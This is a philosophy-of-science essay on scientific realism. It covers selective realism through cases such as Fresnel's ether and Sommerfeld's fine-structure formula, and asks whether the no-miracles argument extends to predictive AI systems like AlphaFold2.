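Some recent work tries to identify claims that scientists will never have to give up. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers thinks a claim is safe if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if they belong to a large, international and diverse community. Outsiders can use this test without assessing the evidence themselves. In 2023, Vickers and his colleagues tried out a way of measuring such agreement. They asked roughly 20,000 scientists in 12 countries whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19, and about a third replied.

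The claim that continents don't move would probably have failed Vickers's test. Most American geologists rejected continental drift, but Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain defended it. The ether is a harder case, because nearly all physicists in the 1880s believed in it. Vickers can reply that they were a small and mostly European group, so they could more easily share a mistake. A critic may suspect that he has set the standard just high enough to exclude the known failures. Even if he has, scientists can still test the standard on future cases, because a single claim that meets it and later proves false would count heavily against it.

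## Which parts of a successful theory does its success support?

Many realists respond to the case of the ether by arguing that the success of nineteenth-century optics supported only some parts of the theory of light, and that the ether was not one of them. This is selective realism, the view that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced that success.

Selective realists disagree about which parts of a theory its success supports. Structural realists believe in the relations that the theory's equations describe, deployment realists believe the claims scientists used to derive its successes, and entity realists believe that some of its objects exist. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) lists these as the three main forms of selective realism.

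### From Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field

When light strikes glass, some of it bounces off and the rest passes through at a different angle. In 1823 Fresnel worked out how much the glass reflects. He took light to be a sideways vibration of the ether, which he treated as an elastic solid. Let I, R and X be the sizes of the vibration in the incoming, reflected and refracted light. Let *i* and *r* be the angles that the incoming and refracted rays make with a line perpendicular to the surface. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, his reasoning was roughly this:

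1. The ether does not tear at the surface, so the vibrations on the two sides match: I + R = X.
2. No energy disappears. If the ether is denser in glass than in air but equally stiff, then sin *r* cos *i* (I² − R²) = sin *i* cos *r* X².
3. Dividing the energy equation by the matching equation and rearranging gives R/I = −sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*).

The minus sign means that reflection reverses the vibration. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the rays, he found R/I = tan(*i* − *r*)/tan(*i* + *r*).

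Suppose light strikes ordinary glass at 30°. The glass bends it to about 19.5°, so *i* − *r* is 10.5° and *i* + *r* is 49.5°. R/I is then −0.24 from the sine equation and 0.16 from the tangent equation. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects 5.8% of the light that vibrates parallel to the surface and 2.5% of the light that vibrates in the plane of the incoming and reflected rays. When light strikes at about 56°, *i* + *r* is 90° and the tangent equation gives no reflection, which David Brewster had already found by experiment.

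In Maxwell's theory, light consists of electric and magnetic fields that oscillate at right angles to each other. Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's equations from this theory in 1875. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, so I + R = X again, though I, R and X are now field strengths. The energy equation also stays the same, except that glass's stronger response to electric fields replaces a denser ether. Physicists kept the equations when they later dropped the ether.

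### Believing the structure

John Worrall introduced the modern version of structural realism in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted "the best of both worlds", a view that takes account of both the no-miracles argument and the history of abandoned theories. On his view, Fresnel was completely wrong about what light is, but his theory's success was no miracle because he was right about light's structure.

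Worrall recognised that equations rarely survive unchanged. More often, the old equations are close to the new ones only in certain conditions. In Newton's physics, a passenger on a train and someone on the platform agree about when everything happens, but in Einstein's they disagree slightly. For a train moving at 30 metres per second and two events a kilometre apart along the track, the disagreement is about a third of a trillionth of a second, so Newton's equations are very accurate for trains.

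Norton (2026), in *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms*, points out that ignoring this tiny difference means discarding the most distinctive idea in Einstein's theory, that observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous. It is then unclear how much structure the two theories share. Norton also finds no agreement about what structure is, since philosophers have variously defined it by formulas, sets, graphs and groups of symmetries.

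Psillos raises a different worry, quoted in Stemeroff (2022), that keeping old structure may be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists may keep equations because they are familiar and useful. An empiricist can add that Fresnel's equations relate angles and brightnesses, which anyone can measure. Van Fraassen could believe that much without being a realist. So structural realists need to say that Fresnel was right about something behind the measurements, such as how vibrations match at the surface.

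### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the unobservable world. Suppose a theory's structural claim is that there are three unobservable things and some relation that puts them in order. A spoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat satisfy this claim, because we can list them and let the relation be "comes earlier in the list". In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so any three objects satisfy the claim, and we learn from it only that there are at least three things.

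Structural realists can add that the relation has to fit what we observe. They replace each of the theory's terms for something unobservable with "something", so that "electrons cause these flashes" becomes "something causes these flashes". But Newman's reasoning still applies to the unobservable part. If "causes" also stands for an unspecified relation, the resulting claim is true whenever the theory is empirically adequate and the world contains enough objects. Structural realists would then be claiming hardly more than constructive empiricists do.

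An obvious reply is that the list doesn't count because "comes earlier in the list" is not a real relation in nature. This has the same problem as the reply that "Minnesotan" is not a real feature of the weather. To use it, structural realists need to know which relations are real, and that is more than knowing the structure.

Some structural realists accept this drawback. James Ladyman and Don Ross hold that structure is "modal", meaning it includes what would happen in other circumstances. Fresnel's equations imply how much light the glass would have reflected if the light had arrived at 40° instead, whereas our list implies nothing about what would happen if we moved the spoon. Ladyman and Ross also suggest that structure is all there is, with no underlying things, but one can accept their point about other circumstances without accepting this further claim.

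Saatsi (2005) thinks philosophers have largely misunderstood Newman's problem. He sees it as a problem of unintended models, which are collections of objects that satisfy a theory's formal claims but aren't what the theory is about. He proposes believing in the properties responsible for a theory's success, which very different things can share. Being a clock is such a property, since a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. In Fresnel's case, a realist could believe that light has some sideways vibration that matches across the surface and carries energy in proportion to its square. Both an elastic solid and an electric field can have this property.

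### Believing the parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Psillos look at which parts of a theory are used to derive its successful results. Kitcher says that no sensible realist should think a theory's success justifies the parts that were not used. Psillos argues that evidence supports a theory's claims to different degrees, according to how much each contributed to the success. On this view, Laplace's success with the speed of sound did not support his belief that heat is a fluid, because that belief did not contribute to the result.

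Psillos also gives a test for whether a hypothesis is indispensable to a successful prediction. Suppose that a hypothesis H yields the prediction together with other hypotheses and background assumptions. H is indispensable if the rest do not yield the prediction without H, and no other available hypothesis consistent with the rest could replace H.

Fresnel's derivation used his belief that the ether is denser in glass, which he needed for the energy equation. In the 1830s, however, James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann derived the same equations from an ether that is equally dense everywhere but varies in stiffness. They also had to turn Fresnel's direction of vibration by 90°. Psillos's test is applied to one hypothesis at a time, so Fresnel's claim about density may pass as indispensable even though it could be replaced together with his claim about the direction of vibration. Both derivations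 worked because Fresnel's vibration behaves like the electric field in Maxwell's later theory, and MacCullagh's and Neumann's behaves like the magnetic field.

Timothy Lyons objects that scientists have often used false claims to derive novel predictions. For example, Johannes Kepler believed that the Sun sends out a force that sweeps the planets around as the Sun turns, and he concluded in 1609 that the Sun must spin. Astronomers soon confirmed this by watching sunspots move across its face. But no such force exists. A realist cannot replace Kepler's claim with a weaker, true one, such as that the Sun exerts some influence on the planets, because the Sun's spin does not follow from that.

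A realist can reply that the prediction was not very risky. Kepler guessed that the Sun turns in about three days, but it takes about 25, so he was right only that it spins and in which direction. This reply answers the example by questioning the quality of the prediction, rather than by separating the parts of the theory that contributed to the prediction from those that did not.

In *Against Selective Realism(s)*, Tulodziecki (2017) argues that even updated versions of the strategy fail for the nineteenth-century zymotic theory, which compared disease to fermentation. The physician William Farr thought that poisonous vapours from decaying matter spread cholera. He expected the vapours to be thickest near the Thames, which would explain why deaths in London in 1849 fell steadily with height above the river. The actual cause was contaminated water.

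### Is the choice made in hindsight?

Kyle Stanford thinks selective realists can pick out the working parts of a past theory only because they know which parts later theories kept. In his view, nineteenth-century physicists would have found light waves without an ether unintelligible, so they would have put the ether on any list of parts to believe. If a realist today calls the surviving parts "working", she will find that the working parts survived in any history where something survived.

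Norton gives an example of how judgements change. In the eighteenth century, James Bradley explained why stars seem to shift slightly over the year. The Earth's motion changes the direction starlight seems to come from, just as rain seems to slant towards someone running through it. Because the Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, the shift is about 20 arcseconds (a little under 0.006 degrees). Bradley could reasonably have credited the explanation's success to Newton's rule for adding velocities. That rule is wrong at speeds near that of light, and physicists now say only that it gives nearly the right angle in this case.

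Psillos can answer that he defines his test without reference to later theories. He also argues that some scientists were cautious at the time. Joseph Black, for instance, studied heat without committing himself to caloric.

Vickers argues that realists can answer the historical cases without identifying which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. They only need to show that the success did not support the parts scientists later rejected. He also thinks that a claim may contribute to a theory's success without deserving belief. Bohr used electron orbits to derive the lines of ionised helium, but the orbits mattered because they implied that the atom has particular energy levels. The realist can believe in the levels and stay neutral about the orbits.

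Boge points out that the claim can be weakened further. Real spectral lines have a width, so the atom's energies can't be perfectly sharp levels either, and it is enough that they cluster around certain values. Perhaps an even weaker claim would do. If the realist always retreats to the weakest claim that yields the observations, she may end up believing only in the observations.

*Operational Theories as Structural Realism* (2022) describes a form of structural realism that explains past success by lasting structure without claiming that we can always tell which structures will last. This position is consistent with all the historical cases, but it doesn't help a physicist decide which of her equations to believe.

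### Properties and entities

In his version, Anjan Chakravartty distinguishes detection properties, which are causally connected to what instruments register, from auxiliary properties, which a theory also attributes to things but which the detections do not require. The strength and direction of the light's vibration affect how bright a reflection looks. Whether the vibration is the motion of an elastic solid makes no further difference to the measurement, so a realist in 1823 could have left that claim out. Chakravartty's view also gives a reply to Newman, because it concerns relations between particular causal properties.

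But scientists rely on theory to work out which properties a detector responds to. Fresnel would have said that his eye responded to moving ether. Chakravartty recommends making only the smallest causal claim that the detection requires, but a scientist may not realise how small that claim could be until someone offers another account of the detection.

Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright focus on things that scientists can use or identify as causes. Cartwright thinks the laws of physics are false but that we can still believe in causes. If a doctor says that an infection caused a fever, the explanation works only if there is an infection. Hacking was impressed by physicists searching for free quarks who changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". Nobody ever used the ether to change something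 else, so Hacking's test gives no reason to believe in it.

Norton replies that Hacking mostly reports how convinced experimenters are, which doesn't show that the evidence justifies their conviction. Physicists become just as convinced of relativity when it keeps giving them right answers. Hacking says manipulation is special because it requires a good understanding of an entity's causal powers, but Norton finds no argument for treating manipulation differently from other successes.

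Priestley's experiment with red lead shows why that understanding matters. He thought he was adding phlogiston, and he got the metal he expected. An entity realist can say that Priestley was manipulating hydrogen and had misunderstood what it was. But then success in manipulating a thing does not show that our description of it is right. Hacking's test also leaves out anything nobody can manipulate, so he was doubtful about black holes.

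Norton notes that structural and entity realists disagree directly. Structural realists trust the relations a theory describes but doubt the entities it posits, while Hacking, an entity realist, trusts that electrons exist but expects the theories about them to change.

### Sommerfeld's formula

In Bohr's 1913 model, the energy of hydrogen's electron depends on a single whole number, n. Closer measurements show that hydrogen's spectral lines are really groups of very close lines, called the fine structure. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained this by letting the electron move in ellipses and applying Einstein's relativity to its motion. He derived this formula for its energy:

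E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z² / [n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²)]²)

Here m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, α is a constant equal to about 1/137, and Z is the number of protons in the nucleus. The number n_φ measures the electron's motion around the nucleus, and n_r measures its motion toward and away from it. Their sum is Bohr's n.

For n = 2, the electron can follow a circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) or a long ellipse (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1). These orbits have the same energy in Bohr's model, but an electron on the ellipse moves faster near the nucleus, so relativity affects it more. By Sommerfeld's formula, the two energies differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 75,000 of the energy needed to remove the electron. This difference splits hydrogen's red line by about 0.016 nanometres. Friedrich Paschen's measurements on ionised helium agreed well with the formula.

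Electrons don't follow ellipses, however, and physicists now attribute the fine structure to an interaction between the electron's orbital motion and its spin, which Sommerfeld didn't know about. Yet Paul Dirac's 1928 combination of quantum mechanics and relativity gave the same formula, with n_φ replaced by a number that includes spin. The physicist Ralph Kronig, quoted in BSPS's *Sommerfeld’s Miracle*, called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

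This case is particularly awkward for realists, and Vickers wrote in 2012 that the selective strategy almost certainly couldn't handle it. In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers (2018) changes his mind. He first rejects some easy replies, such as that Sommerfeld's success was imperfect. The formula gives only the energies, and physicists needed further rules to determine which jumps between them produce visible lines. They tried six versions of these rules between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted perfectly. But most physicists thought the successes far outweighed these problems, and in early 1925 Werner Heisenberg still wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape".

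Many physicists think that Sommerfeld used the wrong mechanics and left out spin, and that these two errors happened to cancel. If so, his success was luck and supports no part of his theory.

Vickers first considers the case without relativity. Sommerfeld's rules made n_φ and n_r whole numbers. A later approximation to quantum mechanics adds one half to each, so Sommerfeld's rules were wrong. But Bohr's energies depend only on the sum of the two numbers. Adding both halves raises the sum by one, and the possible sums are still 1, 2, 3 and so on. Leaving out the halves therefore didn't change the energies, so it can't have cancelled another error. Physicists also get the same energies if they remove a term from Schrödinger's equation, which leaves an equation of classical mechanics.

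Vickers then argues that both theories change in parallel when physicists add relativity. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity makes the ellipse slowly rotate, so the electron traces a rosette. In Dirac's theory, it introduces spin. Neither physicist assumed the effect in advance. Lawrence Biedenharn showed in 1983 that a change of viewpoint that removes the rotation from Sommerfeld's calculation corresponds exactly to a step that removes spin from Dirac's. Vickers concludes that Sommerfeld had enough of the right structure, even though his picture of the atom was wrong.

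Calculations by the physicist Stefan Keppeler raise a difficulty for this answer. Using a theory that is partly classical and partly quantum, he found that the effect of the missing halves does cancel the effect of spin. If we add the halves to Sommerfeld's relativistic calculation without including spin, the gap between the two energies for n = 2 is 8/3 times its correct size. So the halves greatly change the fine structure, even though they don't affect Bohr's energies.

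Vickers replies that spin has a different meaning in Keppeler's theory, and that nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what it contributes. This is a fair reason not to apply Keppeler's result directly to Dirac's theory. But Vickers also says that Sommerfeld's derivation would have worked equally well with the halves, and for the fine structure that is true only if spin, or something equivalent, is added along with them. The parallel that Biedenharn found therefore supports the realist more strongly than the argument that the halves made no difference.

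Vickers adds that it was easier to get hydrogen's energies right than one might think, because several different models of the atom yield the same energies as Bohr's. In astronomy, by contrast, a slight error in the Sun's position leads to a slight error in the predicted length of an eclipse. Bohr's success is therefore weaker evidence. Vickers thinks it should raise our confidence in the mathematical structure a lot and in the orbits a little, because no one in 1916 could have separated the two cleanly. Selective realism then becomes a matter of degree, which makes it more believable as advice to a working physicist and harder to refute, since a part that later turns out false may still have deserved a little confidence.

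### Successful models that contradict one another

Realists can usually say that a new theory kept the working parts of the old one. In 2021 Boge argued that this reply doesn't help when successful models exist side by side and their working parts conflict. His main example is again the models of the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats protons and neutrons as strongly interacting, like molecules in a drop of water, and gives good estimates of the energy that holds nuclei together. The shell model treats them as moving almost independently, and explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

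If each assumption is essential to its model's success, the selective realist has equally good reason to believe both, but they can't both be true. She also can't choose between them by looking at what a later theory kept, because neither model has replaced the other. Boge thinks fields like this are probably uncommon, though he finds another example in the measurement of mental abilities. He argues that even a few such cases are a problem for the general idea that a theory's success shows which of its parts are true.

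A selective realist can reply that the assumptions were stronger than necessary. Particles in a nucleus do interact strongly, but a quantum rule called the exclusion principle stops them from entering states that others already occupy. This blocks most collisions, so the particles move almost as if they were independent. The shell model needs only this weaker claim, which is compatible with strong forces. Nuclear physicists can defend the weaker claim because the exclusion principle separately explains why it holds. In a field without such an explanation, the realist would be weakening the claims only to avoid the contradiction.

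### Naming the supported parts in advance

To show that selective realism does more than describe history, a realist would have to say which parts of a current theory its success supports, then wait to see whether those parts last. Norton doubts that this is possible with any certainty. He and Jon Bain found that the Hamiltonian, the part of electron theory that expresses the electron's energy mathematically, had stayed remarkably stable since J.J. Thomson's work in 1897. But Thomson had no way of knowing that this part would last. He also had good evidence that electrons were charged classical particles, and Norton thinks it would have been irrational to ignore that evidence.

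Even in hindsight, it can be hard to decide which parts of a theory its success supports. Norton gives the example of Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on heat engines. Carnot proved that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. His proof depended on the false assumption that an engine lets heat flow from hot to cold without using any up, as a waterwheel uses up no water. The result is right, but Rudolf Clausius later had to replace the assumption with a new principle, that heat does not flow from cold to hot by itself.

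Before a theory is replaced, scientists can sometimes partly work out which of its parts its success supports by deriving the same prediction in different ways. By 1840, anyone who compared Fresnel's derivation with MacCullagh's or Neumann's could see that the reflection of light gave little support to any particular view of the ether's density, and that all three derivations required the vibrations to match at the surface and energy to be conserved. Both requirements survived in Maxwell's theory.

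But all three men also assumed an ether. Comparing their derivations would not have cast doubt on the ether, because nobody yet had a derivation that didn't assume it. Scientists can therefore use this test to find some of the parts that a success does not support, but not to rule out an assumption that everyone shares.

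## Does the argument apply to an AI system that predicts well?

A realist about electrons believes a theory that can be written down, but a neural network contains no statements to believe. In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued that the no-miracles argument still applies to AI systems that scientists use for prediction, provided we change its conclusion. One such system is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

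### Replacing truth with accuracy

Rowbottom and his colleagues replace approximate truth with accurate representation. They treat truth as a special case of accurate representation, since a true sentence represents the world correctly, as a good map does. Realists about science often need the same replacement, because many philosophers now think of a theory as a collection of models rather than a list of sentences. Like approximate truth, accuracy comes in degrees. For example, a pendulum with friction and regular pushes is a more accurate model of a grandfather clock than one that swings freely forever.

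A harder problem is that many philosophers think nothing represents anything unless somebody intends it to. Ronald Giere argued that resemblance is not enough for representation, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Resemblance also works in both directions, so a sitter resembles their portrait, but the sitter doesn't represent it. Giere concluded that somebody has to decide which resemblances matter and what stands for what.

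Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that a representation has to be *about* something, but that this doesn't require intentions. According to the leading naturalistic theories of mind, brain states are about things because of what causes them, how they are organised or what they do for the animal. On these theories, a frog's nerve cells can represent flies even though nobody intends them to. If brains can represent in this way, networks might too. This reply should appeal to realists who accept those theories, but it has no force against someone who rejects them.

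Nobody can point to a theory inside a network, but scientists also need more than a theory to make predictions. To show that the known planets could not account for the motion of Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier needed Newton's law, the planets' masses, a model that treated them as points, and many mathematical approximations. To locate Neptune, he also relied on the Titius–Bode law, despite its large error for that planet. Rowbottom and his colleagues conclude that success supports the accuracy of everything used to make a prediction, taken as a whole. This conclusion can be applied to a network as a whole, but it means that a successful network may contain parts as inaccurate as the Titius–Bode law.

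### An argument with a condition

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, set out the argument and criticise it. In its 2024 form it is roughly this, for an AI system from a group in which a known share of systems succeed:

1. If the system accurately represents what its task is about, it will probably succeed.
2. If it does not, it will probably fail.
3. So if it succeeds, it probably represents what its task is about accurately.

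The known success rate is there to meet the base-rate objection, as in Dawid and Hartmann's argument about theories.

Rowbottom and his colleagues claim only that this argument is as good as the one about scientific theories, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. An anti-realist can use the same comparison to reject both, arguing that if a network's success is poor evidence that it has found the hidden structure of its subject, then the success of physics is poor evidence for electrons. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) had already suggested that machine learning might lead to a victory for anti-realism, because it predicts so well without any claims about what exists.

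The argument about AI has the same form as the one about science, but its premises may be weaker. A physicist who proposes a law with one adjustable constant has few ways to make it fit the data, whereas a network has millions of adjustable numbers. An inaccurate network may therefore succeed more easily than a false law.

### Does training explain the success?

Engineers train a network to predict well, but Rowbottom and his colleagues argue that this explains how the network came to be as it is, not why a network in that state gets the right answers. AlphaFold2 would predict just as well if it had appeared on its owner's computers by accident with the same numbers inside it. Leplin made the same kind of point about Wimbledon finalists. Kelly (2026) argues similarly in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that calling language models "pattern-matching engines" names the pressure that produced these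 systems without describing the systems themselves.

The reply is right about explanation, but a network's training still affects what its success is evidence for. What a student now remembers explains her full marks in a geography exam, however she came to remember it. But if we find out that she saw the questions the night before, her marks are no longer good evidence that she knows much geography. Similarly, we need to know how engineers trained and tested a network to judge how easily it could have succeeded without being accurate.

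### Could an inaccurate system succeed?

The simplest way for an AI system to give correct answers is to memorise them. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly, though nothing in the photographs connected them with their labels. On new examples, such a network does no better than chance. Pizzochero and Ratti say that Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, in their later work, assume that empirical success takes more than correct answers about training examples.

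New examples may still be very similar to old ones. Suppose a network learns the time of sunrise in Oslo for most days of the year. It can interpolate the missing days by drawing a smooth curve between the days it has seen. Its answers for Oslo will be excellent even if nothing inside it corresponds to the tilt of the Earth's axis, but they would be useless for predicting sunrise in Quito.

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as we like. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, grants that from one point of view networks are just adjustable functions fitted to data. A good fit from something so flexible is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced the data, as it was with Ptolemy's circles.

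Whether the Oslo network is a counterexample to the second premise depends on what its task is about. If the task is about the yearly pattern of sunrise times, the network represents that pattern accurately, so it isn't a counterexample. But then the conclusion tells us little beyond the fact that the network predicts sunrises well. If the task is about the Earth's motion, the conclusion would be much more interesting, but the premise is false, because a network can easily succeed without representing that motion. Rowbottom and his colleagues accept that it isn't always obvious what a system has learned to represent.

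Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts and do not represent the world directly. If he is right, their success at predicting text is evidence about the world only to the extent that the texts themselves are.

### Testing a network at another hospital

Researchers can test whether a network has learned more than the peculiarities of its training data by using it under a distribution shift, meaning in conditions that differ from those of its training. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network on up to 32,000 small tissue images from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They then tested it on images from slides not used in training and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen cancerous image above a randomly chosen healthy one, where guessing would give 50%.

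The figure was 98% on new slides from the same hospital and 94% at a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The network had evidently learned something about cancerous tissue that did not depend on the first hospital's methods.

Pizzochero and Ratti still think that most of these successes are closer to accommodation than to prediction, where accommodation means agreement with what the network was built to fit. In their view, training selects a network for the patterns it captures, not for its answers to individual images, so an image that is new to the network but shows only those patterns doesn't test a genuine prediction.

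They tried to measure how new each image was to the network. The network encodes every image as a list of 512 numbers, which they scaled to have length 1, so that similar images get similar lists. They then calculated:

prediction score = average distance to the *k* nearest training images / √2

A score of 0 means that the network encodes the image exactly like its nearest training images, and a score of 1 means that the encodings have nothing in common. With *k* = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So the network did better on images that it encoded more like its training images. The scores were also low when a large protein model encoded 300 proteins that entered a database years after its training.

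Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the AI argument faces a dilemma. If success requires pure novel predictions, networks never achieve it. If success at a second hospital is enough, that success is no miracle, because the way training selected the network explains it.

But we should also expect a low score from an accurate network. If a network had learned exactly what makes tissue cancerous and ignored everything else, it would encode the second hospital's images much like the first's, however different they looked to us. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the two sets of images were similar to begin with, or whether they differed and the network detected what they had in common.

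Their standard for prediction is also very demanding. In Musgrave's example, a scientist's third measurement fell on the line she had already fitted, so by this standard her success looks more like accommodation than prediction. Yet she could not have known before measuring that the pattern would continue. Pizzochero and Ratti say that theories such as general relativity are different, because Einstein also relied on principles that he did not get by fitting data.

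Pizzochero and Ratti themselves explain the result at the second hospital by saying that the network captured patterns of cancerous tissue common to both hospitals, which is close to what Rowbottom and his colleagues wanted to infer. Pizzochero and Ratti also agree that success under such shifts should raise our confidence in a network, but they don't think this is because the success is a novel prediction.

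### Which systems should we count?

To use the argument, we also need to know how often systems in the relevant group succeed, which depends heavily on which group we choose. Suppose that engineers train 200 versions of a network and publish only the best one. Nearly all published systems then succeed, but perhaps only one in 200 of all the trained versions does.

The earlier success rates of 90% for approximately true theories and 10% for false ones don't fit Devitt's group of well-established theories or the group of published AI systems, because they would put each group's overall success rate between 10% and 90%. Inaccurate published systems must succeed far more than 10% of the time, because engineers would not have published them otherwise. Success is therefore poor evidence of a published system's accuracy, for the same reason as in Devitt's group.

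It is also unclear what counts as one system. Pizzochero and Ratti trained their network five times from different random starting points, and all five versions did well. These successes are hardly independent, because the versions shared a design and a data source. If the data had contained a misleading clue, all five would probably have relied on it.

Unlike historians of science, AI researchers can train thousands of networks in simulated environments where they know the correct answer, and can keep a record of the failures. By examining the networks' internal structure, they can then estimate how often a network that represents its environment inaccurately still predicts well. But they have to judge whether that rate holds for a much larger network trained on real data.

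### Do networks represent anything?

Some philosophers reject the argument because they doubt that networks represent anything at all. The disagreement is partly about what "representation" means. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that AI researchers may use the word just for an observed pattern of activity in a network. Philosophers usually mean something that can be right or wrong about something else. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that current claims about large models do not yet meet the philosophers' standard.

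Florian Boge holds that talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor unless a human interprets them. In Newton's law, the letter *m* always stands for mass, but a single number in a network that detects cancer need not stand for anything. An artificial neuron also often responds to several unrelated features.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan replies by comparing networks with toy models, which are very simple, unrealistic models that scientists still learn from. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation on a chequerboard. Each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Unlike a real city, the model has no moving costs and no institutional racism.

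Sullivan adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that such a model can represent a city if we have a key for turning facts about the model into true claims about the city. Here, the claim is that even weak preferences about neighbours make a city *susceptible* to segregation. Similarly, a photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about him as an ordinary one, once we know how to reverse the colours.

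To find the key for a network that diagnoses skin cancer, researchers would work out which features of the image the network relies on and then connect those features to real moles. Sullivan admits that we may not know the key, but adds that networks can suggest possible explanations for scientists to test even if they do not represent anything. But if any key is allowed, representation becomes too easy, because a complicated enough key would let us read facts about Obama off a photograph of someone else.

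Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that comparing neural networks with toy models overlooks how scientists use toy models. People who use Schelling's model decide that the pieces stand for residents and reason about the city by reasoning about the board. With a generic network, they only read its output. Researchers can examine the network's inner workings later, but Kieval thinks this mainly explains the network rather than the thing it makes predictions about.

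Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers have built in knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge gives a network an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate certain kinds of pattern. For example, AlphaFold2's designers made its estimated distances follow the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Kieval thinks well-chosen constraints of this kind give us some reason to believe that a network has learned real structure, and more reason than a generic design does. In his view, this is what makes the network a scientific representation.

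This is plausible advice about when to trust a network, but it doesn't determine which networks are accurate. A generic network might develop the same internal structure as one built on theory. The two would then be equally accurate, though we would have better reason to trust the second. The distinction between the two kinds of network may not be sharp, either. Andrews (2025) argues that all machine learning relies on some theoretical or conceptual assumptions.

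### Quasi-representations

In a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the three original authors raised two doubts about whether the 2024 argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and offered a new version.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, develop this version of the argument, inferring only that successful AI systems contain "quasi-representations", things that would be representations if they were about something. Suppose the cracks in a pavement happened to match the lines of the Paris metro. They would not be a map, because nobody made them or used them as one. But a passenger with a photograph of the cracks could count the stops and change trains in the right places.

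Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider the new argument more plausible because its conclusion is weaker. A network whose internal structure matched the atmosphere's could forecast well without representing anything. That network would be evidence against the second premise of the 2024 version, but it would fit the conclusion of the new one. Boge could therefore accept the new conclusion and still hold that representation requires an interpreter. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that selective realists and anti-realists can accept it too, because quasi-representation can be understood in a very thin sense. They illustrate the idea with GraphCast, an AI weather forecasting system.

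Such a weak conclusion may be trivial. Newman showed that almost any collection of things has a given structure if we can choose the relations freely. A large network contains so many numbers that some could be matched with the atmosphere in some way, whether or not the network forecasts well. If such a match were enough for quasi-representation, nearly every network would have it, and success would be no evidence for it.

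Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge and the charge that quasi-representation is underspecified. Pizzochero and Ratti offer one way to make the idea more demanding. They take quasi-representations to be close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns". For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list dot by dot, but if it shows five evenly spaced bars, we can describe the bars more briefly. On this reading the conclusion is not trivial, because a network that has memorised random labels has found no such pattern.

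In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep networks often contain adequate internal models that track real regularities, and that the networks can in this sense understand their subject. But he thinks they generally fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn unifies different phenomena only weakly.

A network may predict well by relying on a real regularity that isn't the one we care about. For example, the way cancer cells look under one hospital's stain is a pattern in that hospital's images, and a network that relied on it would do well there. The network would contain a quasi-representation of something, but a doctor who wanted to use the network at another hospital would still have to find out what that something was.

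## Have protein and weather models learned the physics they predict?

Proteins and the atmosphere are good cases for testing what a successful network has learned, because scientists already know much of the physics. They can alter a protein or a weather map in ways that have known effects, and check whether the network's predictions change as they should.

### How AlphaFold2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a low-energy shape. In principle, scientists could calculate the shape from the forces between the atoms, but this takes too long for most proteins. AlphaFold2, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), also uses evidence from evolution. It first searches databases for related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to favour a compensating mutation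 in the other, so positions that change together across the related proteins are probably close to each other. The network uses 48 successive blocks to refine its estimates of how each pair of amino acids is related, then places every amino acid in space. It feeds the result back in several times to improve it.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have recently determined but not yet published. AlphaFold2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative among the training structures, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

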